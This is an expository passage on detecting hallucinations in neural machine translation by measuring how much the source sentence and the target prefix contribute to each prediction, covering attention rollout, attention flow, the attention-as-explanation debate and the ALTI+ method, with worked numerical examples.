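# Tracing source and target contributions to detect hallucinations in machine translation

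## How translation models work and what counts as a hallucination

Contribution tracing methods estimate how much each part of a neural network's input influenced each part of its output. Researchers in machine translation have proposed using them to detect hallucinations, which are translations with content that the source sentence does not support. A translation model produces each word from the source sentence and the words of the translation it has already written. If the source had little influence on the output, the translation may be fluent but unrelated to the source.

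### From source sentence to translation

Almost all the models in this literature are Transformers. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the design in *Attention Is All You Need* and tested it on translation. The dimensions below are those of their base model.

To translate the German sentence *Das Zimmer war sauber* ("The room was clean"), the program first cuts it into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary of about 37,000 for English and German together. A common word like *war* is usually one token, while a rare compound may take several. The program then adds a token that marks the end of the sentence. The model replaces each token with a vector of 512 numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, since the rest of the network has no built-in way to represent word order.

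These vectors enter the encoder, a stack of six layers that builds a representation of the source sentence. Each layer begins with self-attention, which moves information between positions in the same sequence. To update the vector for *sauber*, the layer scores every token in the sentence for relevance, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted sum. In this way the vector for *sauber* can absorb the fact that the clean thing is a room. In matrix form the operation is

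$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the queries Q come from the positions that the layer is updating, the keys K from the positions it compares them with, and the values V are the vectors it adds up. The softmax function produces the weights, and dividing by the square root of the key length $d_k$ keeps the scores in a workable range. Each layer runs eight such operations ("heads") side by side with different learned parameters. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

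Each of these blocks has a residual connection, which adds the token's original input vector to the block's output. *Zimmer* therefore reaches the next layer both through the attention weights and directly, and tracing influence through attention weights alone misses the direct route. *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* (2019), a study of syntax in attention patterns, points out that the direct route preserves a significant amount of the original token at each position. This supports the common shortcut of treating the vector at position two as "the vector for *Zimmer*" even several layers up.

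The decoder writes the translation one token at a time. Suppose it has produced the three tokens *The room was*, called the target prefix, and must now predict a fourth. Each of its six layers first applies self-attention to the prefix, with a mask that stops each position from using later ones. The layer then applies cross-attention, in which the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder's final output. The source sentence enters the decoder only through cross-attention. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Ideally, *clean* scores highest and is added to the prefix. The process repeats until the model outputs the end-of-sentence token.

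A decoder trained on millions of English sentences can predict plausible next words from the prefix alone. After *The room was*, it could suggest *clean*, *small* or *lovely*. Only the information arriving through cross-attention favours *clean* over the others.

### Hallucinations and neighbouring errors

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, applied the word to translations "completely untethered from the source material". (Later papers cite this work as Lee et al., after Katherine Lee.) That definition turned out to be too strict. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, had professional translators annotate 3,415 German–English translations and found that many fluent hallucinations keep some link to the source. Their taxonomy, which most later work on detection adopts, has three types:

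- In a fully detached hallucination, nothing in the output has support in the source. A German sentence about moving into the rooms, opening the windows and enjoying the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."
- In a strongly detached hallucination, a large part of the output lacks support. A complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station."
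- An oscillatory hallucination wrongly repeats words or phrases. A definition of the philosophical term aporia became "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

Two translators who labelled the same 400 examples agreed closely on full detachment (kappa 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give) and on oscillation (0.86), but only moderately on strong detachment, the middle category (0.45). This disagreement makes any detector's score on strongly detached cases less certain.

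A mistranslation is a failed attempt to render something in the source. If *sauber* were translated as *dirty*, the meaning would be reversed, but the link to the source word would be obvious. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) turned this into a test for annotators in *HalOmi*, a multilingual collection of annotated translations. Annotators ask whether the source word and the doubtful target word belong to a common category of meaning, whether they have any semantic connection, and whether there is a reasonable theory of how one led to the other. If all three answers are no, the error is a hallucination. Wrong names and dates usually count as mistranslations under this rule. Guerreiro and colleagues also exclude them from hallucinations, while granting that they are critical errors in a production system.

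An omission leaves out source content, as when our sentence is translated as *The room*. Agarwal and colleagues counted some abnormally short outputs as hallucinations, along with outputs that merely copied the source. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) excluded both, and later taxonomies mostly do the same. Hallucinations and omissions overlap in extreme cases. A translation about friendly staff also omits the windows and the view, and in *HalOmi* most full hallucinations are also labelled as full omissions.

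Researchers disagree most about whether output in the wrong language counts as a hallucination. *HalOmi*'s annotators marked garbled or wrong-language text as incomprehensible, and the researchers then discarded it because it does not mislead readers and, unlike a fluent hallucination, can be recognised without consulting the source. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) included it when they examined ChatGPT in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, and reported that the model's hallucinations were mostly wrong-language output, excess text and failed attempts to translate. A good share of these would not count under *HalOmi*'s rules, so it is risky to compare hallucination rates between dedicated translation models and chat models. This report treats wrong-language output as a separate error from hallucination.

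### Why quality scores miss them

Hallucinations are much rarer in translation than in summarising or question answering, possibly because translation is a less open-ended task, as Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues suggest. Earlier studies reported hallucinations in 0.2 to 2% of sentences on text similar to the training data, often with weaker models or noisier data than Guerreiro, Voita and Martins used. In multilingual models, though, the rate is well above 10% for some translation directions, mainly those involving languages with little training data and those out of English.

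Developers usually judge a translation system by a single score over a whole test set. The traditional score is BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short word sequences the output shares with human reference translations. If a system hallucinates on 0.2% of sentences, it produces six hallucinations in a test set of 3,000, too few to change the score much.

BLEU can also miss hallucinations because the test set may not contain the sentences that trigger them. Raunak and colleagues trained a German–English model on 160,000 sentence pairs, then trained others with about 21,000 invalid pairs mixed in. For one of these, they repeated 21 German sentences a thousand times each, every time with a different, unrelated English sentence. The resulting model scored 34.03 BLEU on the ordinary test set, slightly better than the clean model's 33.65. But on those 21 German sentences, 76%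 of its translations were oscillatory hallucinations, while the clean model produced none. The noise was artificial and 21 sentences is a tiny sample, but the experiment shows that a model with a severe fault can still score well on BLEU.

### The idea that detached translations show little source influence

Detecting hallucinations therefore means examining sentences one by one, and the model's internal workings may hold clues. Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks which hallucinate show "signatures in the attention matrix", the table of weights linking each output token to the source tokens. They studied recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence token by token while updating an internal state. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) describe the pattern as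 over-reliance on a small subset of source tokens throughout generation. These were often punctuation or the end-of-sentence token, which carry little of the sentence's content. The evidence was narrow because the hallucinations came from inserting a random token into the source.

Cross-attention weights can show which source tokens the decoder draws on, but not how much the source influences the prediction compared with the target prefix. The weights in each head sum to one at every step, even when the source has little effect on the prediction.

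Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, set out to supply that comparison. They noted that researchers usually blame hallucination on an inappropriately strong influence of the target prefix, and that no existing method measured the balance directly. Their proposal, which uses relevance propagation, divides the influence on each prediction into shares:

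$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{target}) = 1$$

Here $R_t(\text{source})$, the source contribution at step *t*, is the sum of all source tokens' shares, and $R_t(\text{target})$ is the prefix's share. If the source contributes 0.3 when the model picks its fourth word, the three words before it contribute 0.7.

Xu and colleagues call the resulting claim the low source contribution hypothesis and rightly distinguish it from the 2018 observation about attention. The source could account for 80% of the influence on a model's output, with nearly all of that coming from a full stop. The model would then show the 2018 attention pattern even though its source contribution was high.

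Whether hallucinations have a low source contribution is an empirical question. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) argue in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* that low source contribution should identify hallucinations because they are by definition detached from the source. But annotators judge detachment by comparing the source and the translation, whereas source contribution concerns how the model used the source while generating. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins concede that they cannot tell whether their model was detached from the source while it was generating the hallucinations. A model might draw heavily on the source tokens and still produce nonsense, or rely on the target prefix through a predictable stretch of English and translate correctly.

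### Detectors and how to measure them

A source-contribution score is worth using only if it outperforms simpler detectors. Dale, Voita and colleagues divide detectors into internal ones, which use only the translation model itself, and external ones, which need another trained model.

The standard internal baseline is Seq-Logprob, the model's log-probability for its own translation divided by the length:

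$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\log P(y_k \mid y_{<k}, x)$$

Here *x* is the source, $y_k$ the *k*-th output token, $y_{<k}$ the prefix before it and *L* the number of tokens. If the model gave the four words of *The room was clean* probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, their natural logarithms add up to about −1.13, and dividing by four gives −0.28. Without the division, long translations would look suspicious just for being long. A strongly negative score means that the model assigned low probability to its own words, and Guerreiro, Voita and Martins expected this during hallucination. The score takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes these probabilities anyway.

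COMET-QE and LaBSE are the external detectors that come up most often. COMET-QE is a neural network that takes a source sentence and its translation and predicts the translation's quality without a human reference, which a live system doesn't have. LaBSE converts sentences from different languages into vectors (embeddings) that are close together when the sentences have similar meanings. Its detection score is the cosine similarity between the source's vector and the translation's, which is near 1 when they point in the same direction. Both detectors depend on how well the extra model handles the two languages.

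Researchers compare detectors with two measures. Imagine ten translations, three of them hallucinations, in the order in which some detector ranks them from most to least suspicious:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination? | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random non-hallucination. For example, a detector might rank ten translations from most to least suspicious, with the three hallucinations at ranks 1, 2 and 5. Pairing each hallucination with each of the seven other translations gives 21 pairs. The hallucinations at ranks 1 and 2 are ahead of all seven others, and the one at rank 5 is ahead of five, so the detector orders 19 of the 21 pairs correctly. Its AUROC is about 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing.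 *HalOmi* extends this pair-counting to several degrees of severity, so a full hallucination should also rank above a partial one.

Precision at 90% recall is closer to what a user would experience. Recall is the share of all hallucinations that the detector catches, and precision is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations. With three hallucinations, catching two gives a recall of 67%, so reaching 90% means catching all three. The threshold has to go below rank 5 to do this, which flags five translations and gives a precision of 60%.

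Precision falls when hallucinations are rarer, but AUROC does not. If each of the seven good translations is replaced with ten that score the same, AUROC stays at 0.90, but the detector must flag 23 translations to catch the same three hallucinations, and precision drops to 13%. This matters for published results because researchers fill their test collections with suspicious translations to have enough hallucinations to study. About 9% of the translations in the German–English collection are hallucinations, compared with 0.2 to 2% in earlier reports, so a detector would probably have much lower precision in ordinary use than on this collection.

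## Adding up attention across layers

The simplest way to trace influence is to look at the attention weights, which a Transformer computes anyway. In the last layer of the encoder that read *Das Zimmer war sauber*, the position of *sauber* might give a weight of 0.2 to the position of *Zimmer*. The vector at *Zimmer*'s position has already passed through five layers of self-attention. It probably still carries a good deal of *Zimmer*, because of the residual connections, along with some of *Das*, *war* and *sauber*. The layer therefore draws a fifth of its weighted sum from that mixture, and the weight doesn't show how much of that fifth came from the word *Zimmer*.

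In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) showed the effect in a small six-layer encoder trained to read the beginning of an English sentence and predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. After *the key to the cabinets*, the model has to use *key* and ignore *cabinets*. It answered correctly 96% of the time, yet above the third layer its attention weights were almost uniform in the examples they plotted. Looking only at the top layer would suggest that no word mattered more than any other.

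### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's remedy, attention rollout, follows the weights back to the input. It starts by averaging the heads in each layer into one matrix *A*, in which row *i* holds the weights that position *i* gives to every position. Next it allows for the residual connection by adding the identity matrix *I*, which represents each position's own vector, and halving the result so that each row still sums to one:

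$$\hat{A} = 0.5A + 0.5I$$

Finally it multiplies the matrices of all *L* layers, with the last layer on the left:

$$R = \hat{A}_L \hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1$$

Row *i* of *R* estimates how much of each input token has reached position *i* at the top of the stack.

Here is an example with two tokens and two layers. The first token attends only to itself, as it would under a decoder's mask.

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

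Adding the residual connection and multiplying gives

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.37&0.63\end{pmatrix}$$

The second token's row is [0.37, 0.63]. The first token's 0.37 is the sum of two contributions. In the second layer, the second position takes 0.1 from the first position, whose vector comes entirely from the first token. It takes the other 0.9 from its own earlier vector, 0.3 of which came from the first token, and this adds 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Last-layer attention alone would have given the first token 0.2, a little over half of 0.37.

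### Attention flow and the first tests

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the same network as pipes. Each entry of $\hat{A}$ is a pipe's capacity, and a maximum-flow algorithm finds the most that can travel between an input token and a position at the top. A route carries as much as its narrowest pipe allows, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along it. In the example, one route from the first token has pipes of 1 and 0.1 and carries 0.1. The other has pipes of 0.3 and 0.9 and carries 0.3, so the first token's flow is 0.4. The second token's flow is 0.7. The two flows add up to 1.1 because the algorithm computes each maximum separately, so attention flow does not divide influence into shares as rollout does.

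Attention flow is also slower than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema put its running time on the order of $d^2 \cdot n^4$ for *d* layers and *n* tokens, compared with $d \cdot n^2$ for rollout. Doubling the sentence length therefore multiplies the running time by sixteen for attention flow and by four for rollout.

They tested the methods against blank-out, an ablation that replaces each word in turn with an "unknown" token and records how much the probability of the correct answer changes, and against input gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's vector. The table gives average rank correlations for the last layer. A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the words in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The third column comes from DistilBERT, a compact pretrained encoder that was then trained to judge sentiment.

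| Method | Verb task, blank-out | Verb task, gradients | Sentiment, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Attention rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

On the verb task, both methods clearly improve on last-layer attention. However, raw attention in the first layer, where the vectors are still close to single words, had a correlation of 0.69 with blank-out, so much of the benefit may come just from tracing attention back to the input. The verb task is also unusually easy for such methods, since one word settles the answer. On sentiment, where the evidence is often spread over a sentence, none of the three correlated much with the gradients, although that test used only 100 sentences.

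### What rollout leaves out

Rollout is still in common use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists it and relevance propagation as the two attribution methods that have become standard for Transformers. But rollout simplifies the network drastically. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) describes it as keeping the attention process, replacing the residual connections with identity matrices and ignoring everything else.

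One thing rollout ignores is the length of the value vectors that the attention weights multiply. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2. Rollout would still rank the first token nine times higher. This happens in real models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, explains that a head can leave a position almost unchanged by directing its attention to tokens with very short value vectors. The weights must sum to one, so the head can't do this by setting them all to zero. Some of the heavy attention to full stops and end-of-sentence tokens during hallucination could be of this kind. If so, the weights greatly overstate what those tokens contributed.

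Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector helps. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) tested a correction for vector size on a model that estimates a person's pulse from video. The pulse signal comes from the skin, and the correction raised the rollout map's median skin coverage from 0.57 to 0.68, with an improvement in all 141 clips. But value vectors also differ in direction, as *Contribution Weights* (2026) shows with data from Llama 3.1 8B. Two long vectors in opposite directions can cancel out, yet a method that uses only weights and lengths would count both as major contributors.

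Rollout also gives *A* and *I* equal weight for convenience, which assumes that the residual connection always accounts for half of the result. In the example above, the first token's share is 0.37, but it would be 0.68 with no residual connection and 0.16 if the residual connection made up 80% of each layer's output. The true proportion depends on the lengths of the two vectors, which can vary between tokens and layers.

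The calculation omits the feed-forward network in every layer, as *LIG* (2026) notes. This network cannot bring in a new word from another position, but it can amplify or suppress what attention has already brought in.

Rollout also doesn't take the predicted word into account. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that, for image classifiers, rollout produces the same map whichever class has the highest score. In translation, the decoder scores *clean* and *small* from the same final vector, so rollout would give both words the same explanation even if *sauber* made one more likely and the other less likely. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) argue in *ATMAN* that rollout tends to highlight irrelevant tokens because it ignores the output.

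Rollout's most serious gap for hallucination detection is that it has no rule for joining an encoder to a decoder. Its matrices describe one sequence attending to itself, but a translation decoder also attends to the source through cross-attention. If we extended the half-and-half rule to cross-attention, half of every vector would come from the source after the first decoder layer. The second layer would keep half of that vector and take the other half from the source, raising the source's share to 75%. After six layers it would be 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98%. This figure would be the same for every word of every translation, hallucinated or not, because the calculation never uses the attention weights. A useful source contribution therefore requires measuring how much cross-attention and the residual connection each contribute, which ALTI+ was designed to do.

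### What repeated multiplication does to the scores

Multiplying many matrices creates a further problem. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, analysed it mathematically and then measured it. Each new layer replaces every row of the rollout matrix with a weighted average of the existing rows, and averaging tends to make rows alike. They measured the remaining difference with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows:

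$$\kappa(R)=\tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\lVert r_i-r_k\rVert_1$$

The coefficient is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when some pair of rows has no overlap. In the two-token example it is 0.7 after the first layer and 0.63 after the second.

Biccari and colleagues trained Transformers to predict people's ages from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, treating each measurement as a token. The coefficient was 0.17 with three layers, 0.047 with five, below 0.001 with eleven, and about 0.0000015 with twenty. In the deep models, rollout therefore gave practically the same list of influences for every position. The models' accuracy hardly changed with depth.

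The shared list was not flat, and it differed between trained and untrained models, so training did affect it. It is less clear whether that effect is informative. When Biccari and colleagues compared rollout's ranking of all 72 measurements with that of a gradient-based attribution method, the correlation was close to zero at every depth, although the two methods agreed on half or more of the top six on average.

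These models processed tables rather than sentences, and how quickly the effect appears depends on the attention matrices. But if a six-layer translation encoder behaved similarly, the rollout map for *sauber* would be almost the same as the one for *Zimmer*. That would make it harder to tell which source word mattered, but it wouldn't change the total assigned to the source.

In a decoder, the blurring shifts weight towards the start of the text. The first position can attend only to itself, so its row never changes, and if the rows become alike, they must all resemble the first. Ten more layers like the second would raise the first token's share in the example from 0.37 to 0.78. Abnar and Zuidema had studied only encoders, but they warned that both of their methods would be biased towards early tokens in a decoder. They recommended correcting for the number of positions each token can attend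 to.

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, found that the bias can outweigh everything else. They gave question-answering prompts to four decoder-only language models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, then replaced individual tokens and measured how much the answer changed. In the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. Rollout also mostly followed position. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the number of routes through the layers. A 28-layer decoder has 28 routes to the final position from the token just before it, and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions earlier. Rollout adds up all the routes, so a huge number of negligible ones can add up to more than one strong one.

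Their own method scores each token by its single best route. Its scores correlated with the replacement results at 0.52 to 0.68, and it outperformed rollout and attention flow on every dataset. It uses the same head-averaged attention weights as rollout and gives the residual connection the same fixed weight of one half, so a good part of rollout's failure in these models must come from how it adds up the routes. A translation decoder has the same mask over its target prefix, so rollout would probably exaggerate the influence of the first few words of the translation too.

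### Whether attention explains predictions

All of these methods start from attention weights. In 2019, researchers debated whether these weights explain predictions at all, but mostly for recurrent text classifiers with one or two attention layers, where mixing across many layers is not an issue.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The weights correlated only modestly with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how the output changes when a word is removed. For film reviews, the average correlations were between 0.30 and 0.36.

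Jain and Wallace then altered the attention weights while keeping the rest of each trained model fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative film review, the model's attention was on *waste*. When they moved it to *was*, the model still gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The two attention maps would have led readers to credit different words for the same prediction.

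There were exceptions, such as a model that had to recognise diabetes from hospital notes. Words such as *diabetic* almost determined the answer, and altering the attention did change the model's positive predictions. Attention worked as expected where the answer depended on a few unmistakable words, but these are also the cases where an explanation is least needed.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether the weights at least identify which inputs to the attention layer matter. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. Removing the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, which supports using attention weights as a measure of importance. But in their main model, removing the highest weight left the decision unchanged for at least 84% of documents in each of the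 four datasets.

Serrano and Smith also removed inputs one after another until the decision changed, once in order of attention weight and once in order of gradient. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without an encoder, where each vector still represented a single word, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith suggest that recurrent encoders spread the decisive information over many positions, the same difficulty that later led Abnar and Zuidema to propose rollout.

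Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the low correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, whereas Jain and Wallace searched for new weights independently of those parameters and separately for each text. With so much freedom and only a single number to preserve, it is not surprising that they found alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an alternative explanation does not make the original one false.

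Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

- They fixed all attention weights to be equal. On two news datasets accuracy scarcely fell, so the models had little need of attention and those datasets could not settle the question.
- They retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. For some diabetes predictions it varied a lot, which made Jain and Wallace's altered weights look less remarkable.
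- They gave the weights to a simpler classifier that sees each word without its neighbours. On film reviews it scored 0.905 (F1, where 1 is perfect) with the original model's weights and 0.863 with equal weights.
- They trained a complete model to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. Such models existed, but their attention could not move as far from the original as Jain and Wallace's had. Their weights were also poor guides for the simple classifier, which scored 0.700 on film reviews.

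The third test is good evidence that attention weights contain information about which words are useful for a task. But a word can be useful even if a particular model didn't rely on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this, and distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a reader, from faithful ones, which describe how the model reached its output. They concluded that attention could still provide plausible explanations, and that their results were a reason to be cautious about expecting to find a single faithful one.

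Source contribution is meant to measure faithfully what the model used, but a detector can work without a faithful measure. If attention looks different when a model hallucinates, the pattern may be a useful warning even if it explains nothing, and some detectors use raw attention in this way. It is uncertain how far the 2019 results apply to translation. Jain and Wallace left out tasks that generate text, and Serrano and Smith warned that their removal test would be too crude for translation, where the model chooses among so many possible words that almost any interference might change its choice.

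## Computing source and target shares with ALTI+

ALTI+ multiplies across layers, as rollout does, but it measures each token's contribution to a layer instead of assuming that attention and the residual connection count equally. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) introduced ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) for encoder-only models. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) extended it to encoder-decoder models as ALTI+. The method needs only the translation model's vectors and weights, so a detector built on it is internal.

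### Writing a layer's output as a sum

In an encoder layer, the attention heads and the residual connection both add to the new vector for *sauber*, and layer normalisation then rescales the result. To measure how much *Zimmer* contributed, we have to split the final vector into one part per token.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, did this for the attention heads. A head multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices, weights the results and adds them up. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so we can write the part that token *j* adds to position *i* separately:

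$$F_i(x_j)=\sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h\,\alpha_{i,j}^h\,W_V^h\,x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position *j* as it enters the layer, and $\alpha_{i,j}^h$ is the attention weight from position *i* to position *j* in head *h*. The matrix $W_V^h$ turns $x_j$ into a value vector, $W_O^h$ maps the head's result back to the model's full dimension, and the sum runs over all *H* heads.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured contribution by the length of this vector, which corrects for the omission of vector length in rollout. In BERT, a widely used pretrained encoder, the correction mattered most for the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. This token received very large weights, but its vectors tended to be shortest where the weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69). BERT also had shorter vectors for common words, while the attention weights hardly depended on word frequency.

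Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, added the rest of the attention block. The residual connection is easy to include because it is already a sum. Layer normalisation is harder. For a vector *u*, it computes

$$\text{LN}(u)=\frac{u-\mu(u)}{\sigma(u)}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

where $\mu(u)$ and $\sigma(u)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in *u*, and the model has learned the vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$. (The symbol ⊙ means multiplying number by number.) The division by $\sigma(u)$ causes the difficulty, since normalising two vectors separately and adding them gives a different result from normalising their sum.

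The solution is to divide every part by the standard deviation of the complete sum. Once the model has processed the sentence, that standard deviation is a known number, and the remaining steps, apart from adding $\beta$, are linear. If *L* stands for these steps, the output of the block is

$$\tilde{x}_i=\sum_{j}T_i(x_j)+\varepsilon,\qquad T_i(x_j)=\begin{cases}L(F_i(x_j)) & j\neq i\\ L(F_i(x_i)+x_i) & j=i\end{cases}$$

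The second case assigns the residual connection to the token at the same position. The term $\varepsilon$ collects learned constants that belong to no token. The parts add up to exactly the vector that the model computed for this sentence. However, if we deleted *Zimmer*, the attention weights and the standard deviation would change too, so subtracting *Zimmer*'s part from the original vector would not give the vector that the model would then produce.

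Kobayashi and colleagues used the decomposition to check rollout's half-and-half rule, comparing the length of the part from all other positions with that of the part from the token's own position. Other positions accounted for 18.8% on average in BERT and 16.2% in RoBERTa, a similar encoder, whereas rollout's rule gives almost 50%. The share ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% across individual BERT tokens and layers, so replacing one half with a better constant would not solve the problem.

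### Scoring each part by its distance to the output

Ferrando and colleagues had two objections to measuring contributions by length. First, length doesn't account for direction, and the transformed vectors $T_i(x_j)$ point in widely different directions, especially in the early layers. Second, a few dimensions of these models' vectors have disproportionately large values, which can dominate the ordinary (Euclidean) length because it squares every value.

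They instead measured how close each transformed vector is to the output, using the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between corresponding numbers:

$$d_{i,j}=\lVert\tilde{x}_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1$$

To turn distances into shares, they subtracted each one from the Manhattan length of the output, set negative results to zero, and divided by the total:

$$c_{i,j}=\frac{\max(0,\ \lVert\tilde{x}_i\rVert_1-d_{i,j})}{\sum_k\max(0,\ \lVert\tilde{x}_i\rVert_1-d_{i,k})}$$

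If a token adds a zero vector, the distance between that vector and the output equals the output's length, so the token's share is zero.

Suppose the vectors have two numbers instead of 512, the learned constants are zero, and three tokens contribute to the new vector for *sauber*. The tokens' transformed vectors add up to (4, 4), which has a Manhattan length of 8.

| Token | Transformed vector | Euclidean length | Distance to (4, 4) | 8 minus distance | Share |
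|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *sauber* | (3, 1) | 3.16 | 4 | 4 | 0.500 |
| *Zimmer* | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 5 | 3 | 0.375 |
| *war* | (−1, 2) | 2.24 | 7 | 1 | 0.125 |

The vectors for *Zimmer* and *war* are equally long, so a measure based on length would give them equal shares. A measure based on distance gives *Zimmer* three times as large a share as *war*, because the first number in *war*'s vector increases its distance from the output.

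If *war* had contributed (−2, 1), the output would have been (3, 3), with a length of 6. The distance for *war* would have been 7, and the formula would have replaced the difference, −1, with zero. This clipping keeps the shares between 0 and 1, as the later multiplication requires, but it gives a token that worked against the output the same score as one that had no effect. A vector that points in the same direction as the output but is twice as long also scores zero.

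Ferrando and colleagues tested the measure on text classifiers. They removed the tokens that each method ranked highest and averaged the drop in the probability of the predicted class. A larger drop suggests that the method found tokens the model was using. For BERT on short film-review sentences, the average drop was 0.074 with rollout, 0.134 with vector lengths multiplied across layers, 0.223 with the best gradient-based method, 0.300 with Euclidean distance and 0.317 with Manhattan distance. Most of the improvement over vector lengths therefore came from using distance, and choosing Manhattan over Euclidean distance added little. That choice helped more in RoBERTa, where the drop rose from 0.230 to 0.269.

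### From the encoder to the decoder

In the encoder, the rest of the calculation works like rollout. Each layer has a matrix *C* in which row *i* holds the contributions to position *i*, and multiplying these matrices gives the contribution of every source token to every encoder output:

$$C^{\text{enc}}=C^{L}\,C^{L-1}\cdots C^{1}$$

Biccari and colleagues found that repeated multiplication can make the rows of a rollout matrix almost identical, but that does not seem to happen here. Ferrando and colleagues trained a six-layer German–English model and found that, on average, 41% of the contribution to an encoder output came from the source token at the same position. In M2M, a multilingual model with 12 encoder layers, the average was above 47%. If all rows were identical, it would be one divided by the number of tokens, or 5% for a sentence of 20 tokens.

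A decoder layer has two attention blocks, and ALTI+ applies the same decomposition to both. The self-attention block reads only the target prefix, so its contributions divide its output among the prefix tokens. The cross-attention block then adds information from the source:

$$\tilde{y}_t=\text{LN}\Big(\sum_j F^c_t(e_j)+b_O+\tilde{y}^s_t\Big)$$

Here $e_j$ are the encoder outputs, $b_O$ is a learned constant, and $\tilde{y}^s_t$ is the output of the self-attention block, which arrives through the residual connection. The distance formula gives a share to each encoder output and to the residual, a measurement that rollout lacked. These shares sum to 1.

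The residual comes entirely through the self-attention block, so ALTI+ divides its share among the prefix tokens in the proportions already calculated for that block. If the residual has a share of 0.6 and three prefix tokens contributed 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the self-attention output, the tokens receive shares of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12 for the layer.

Combining the decoder layers takes one more step. From the second layer onwards, the vectors at the prefix positions already contain source information that cross-attention added lower down. ALTI+ therefore builds up the source contributions layer by layer:

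$$R^{l}_{t\leftarrow x}=C^{l}_{t\leftarrow y}\,R^{l-1}_{y\leftarrow x}+C^{l}_{t\leftarrow e}\,C^{\text{enc}}$$

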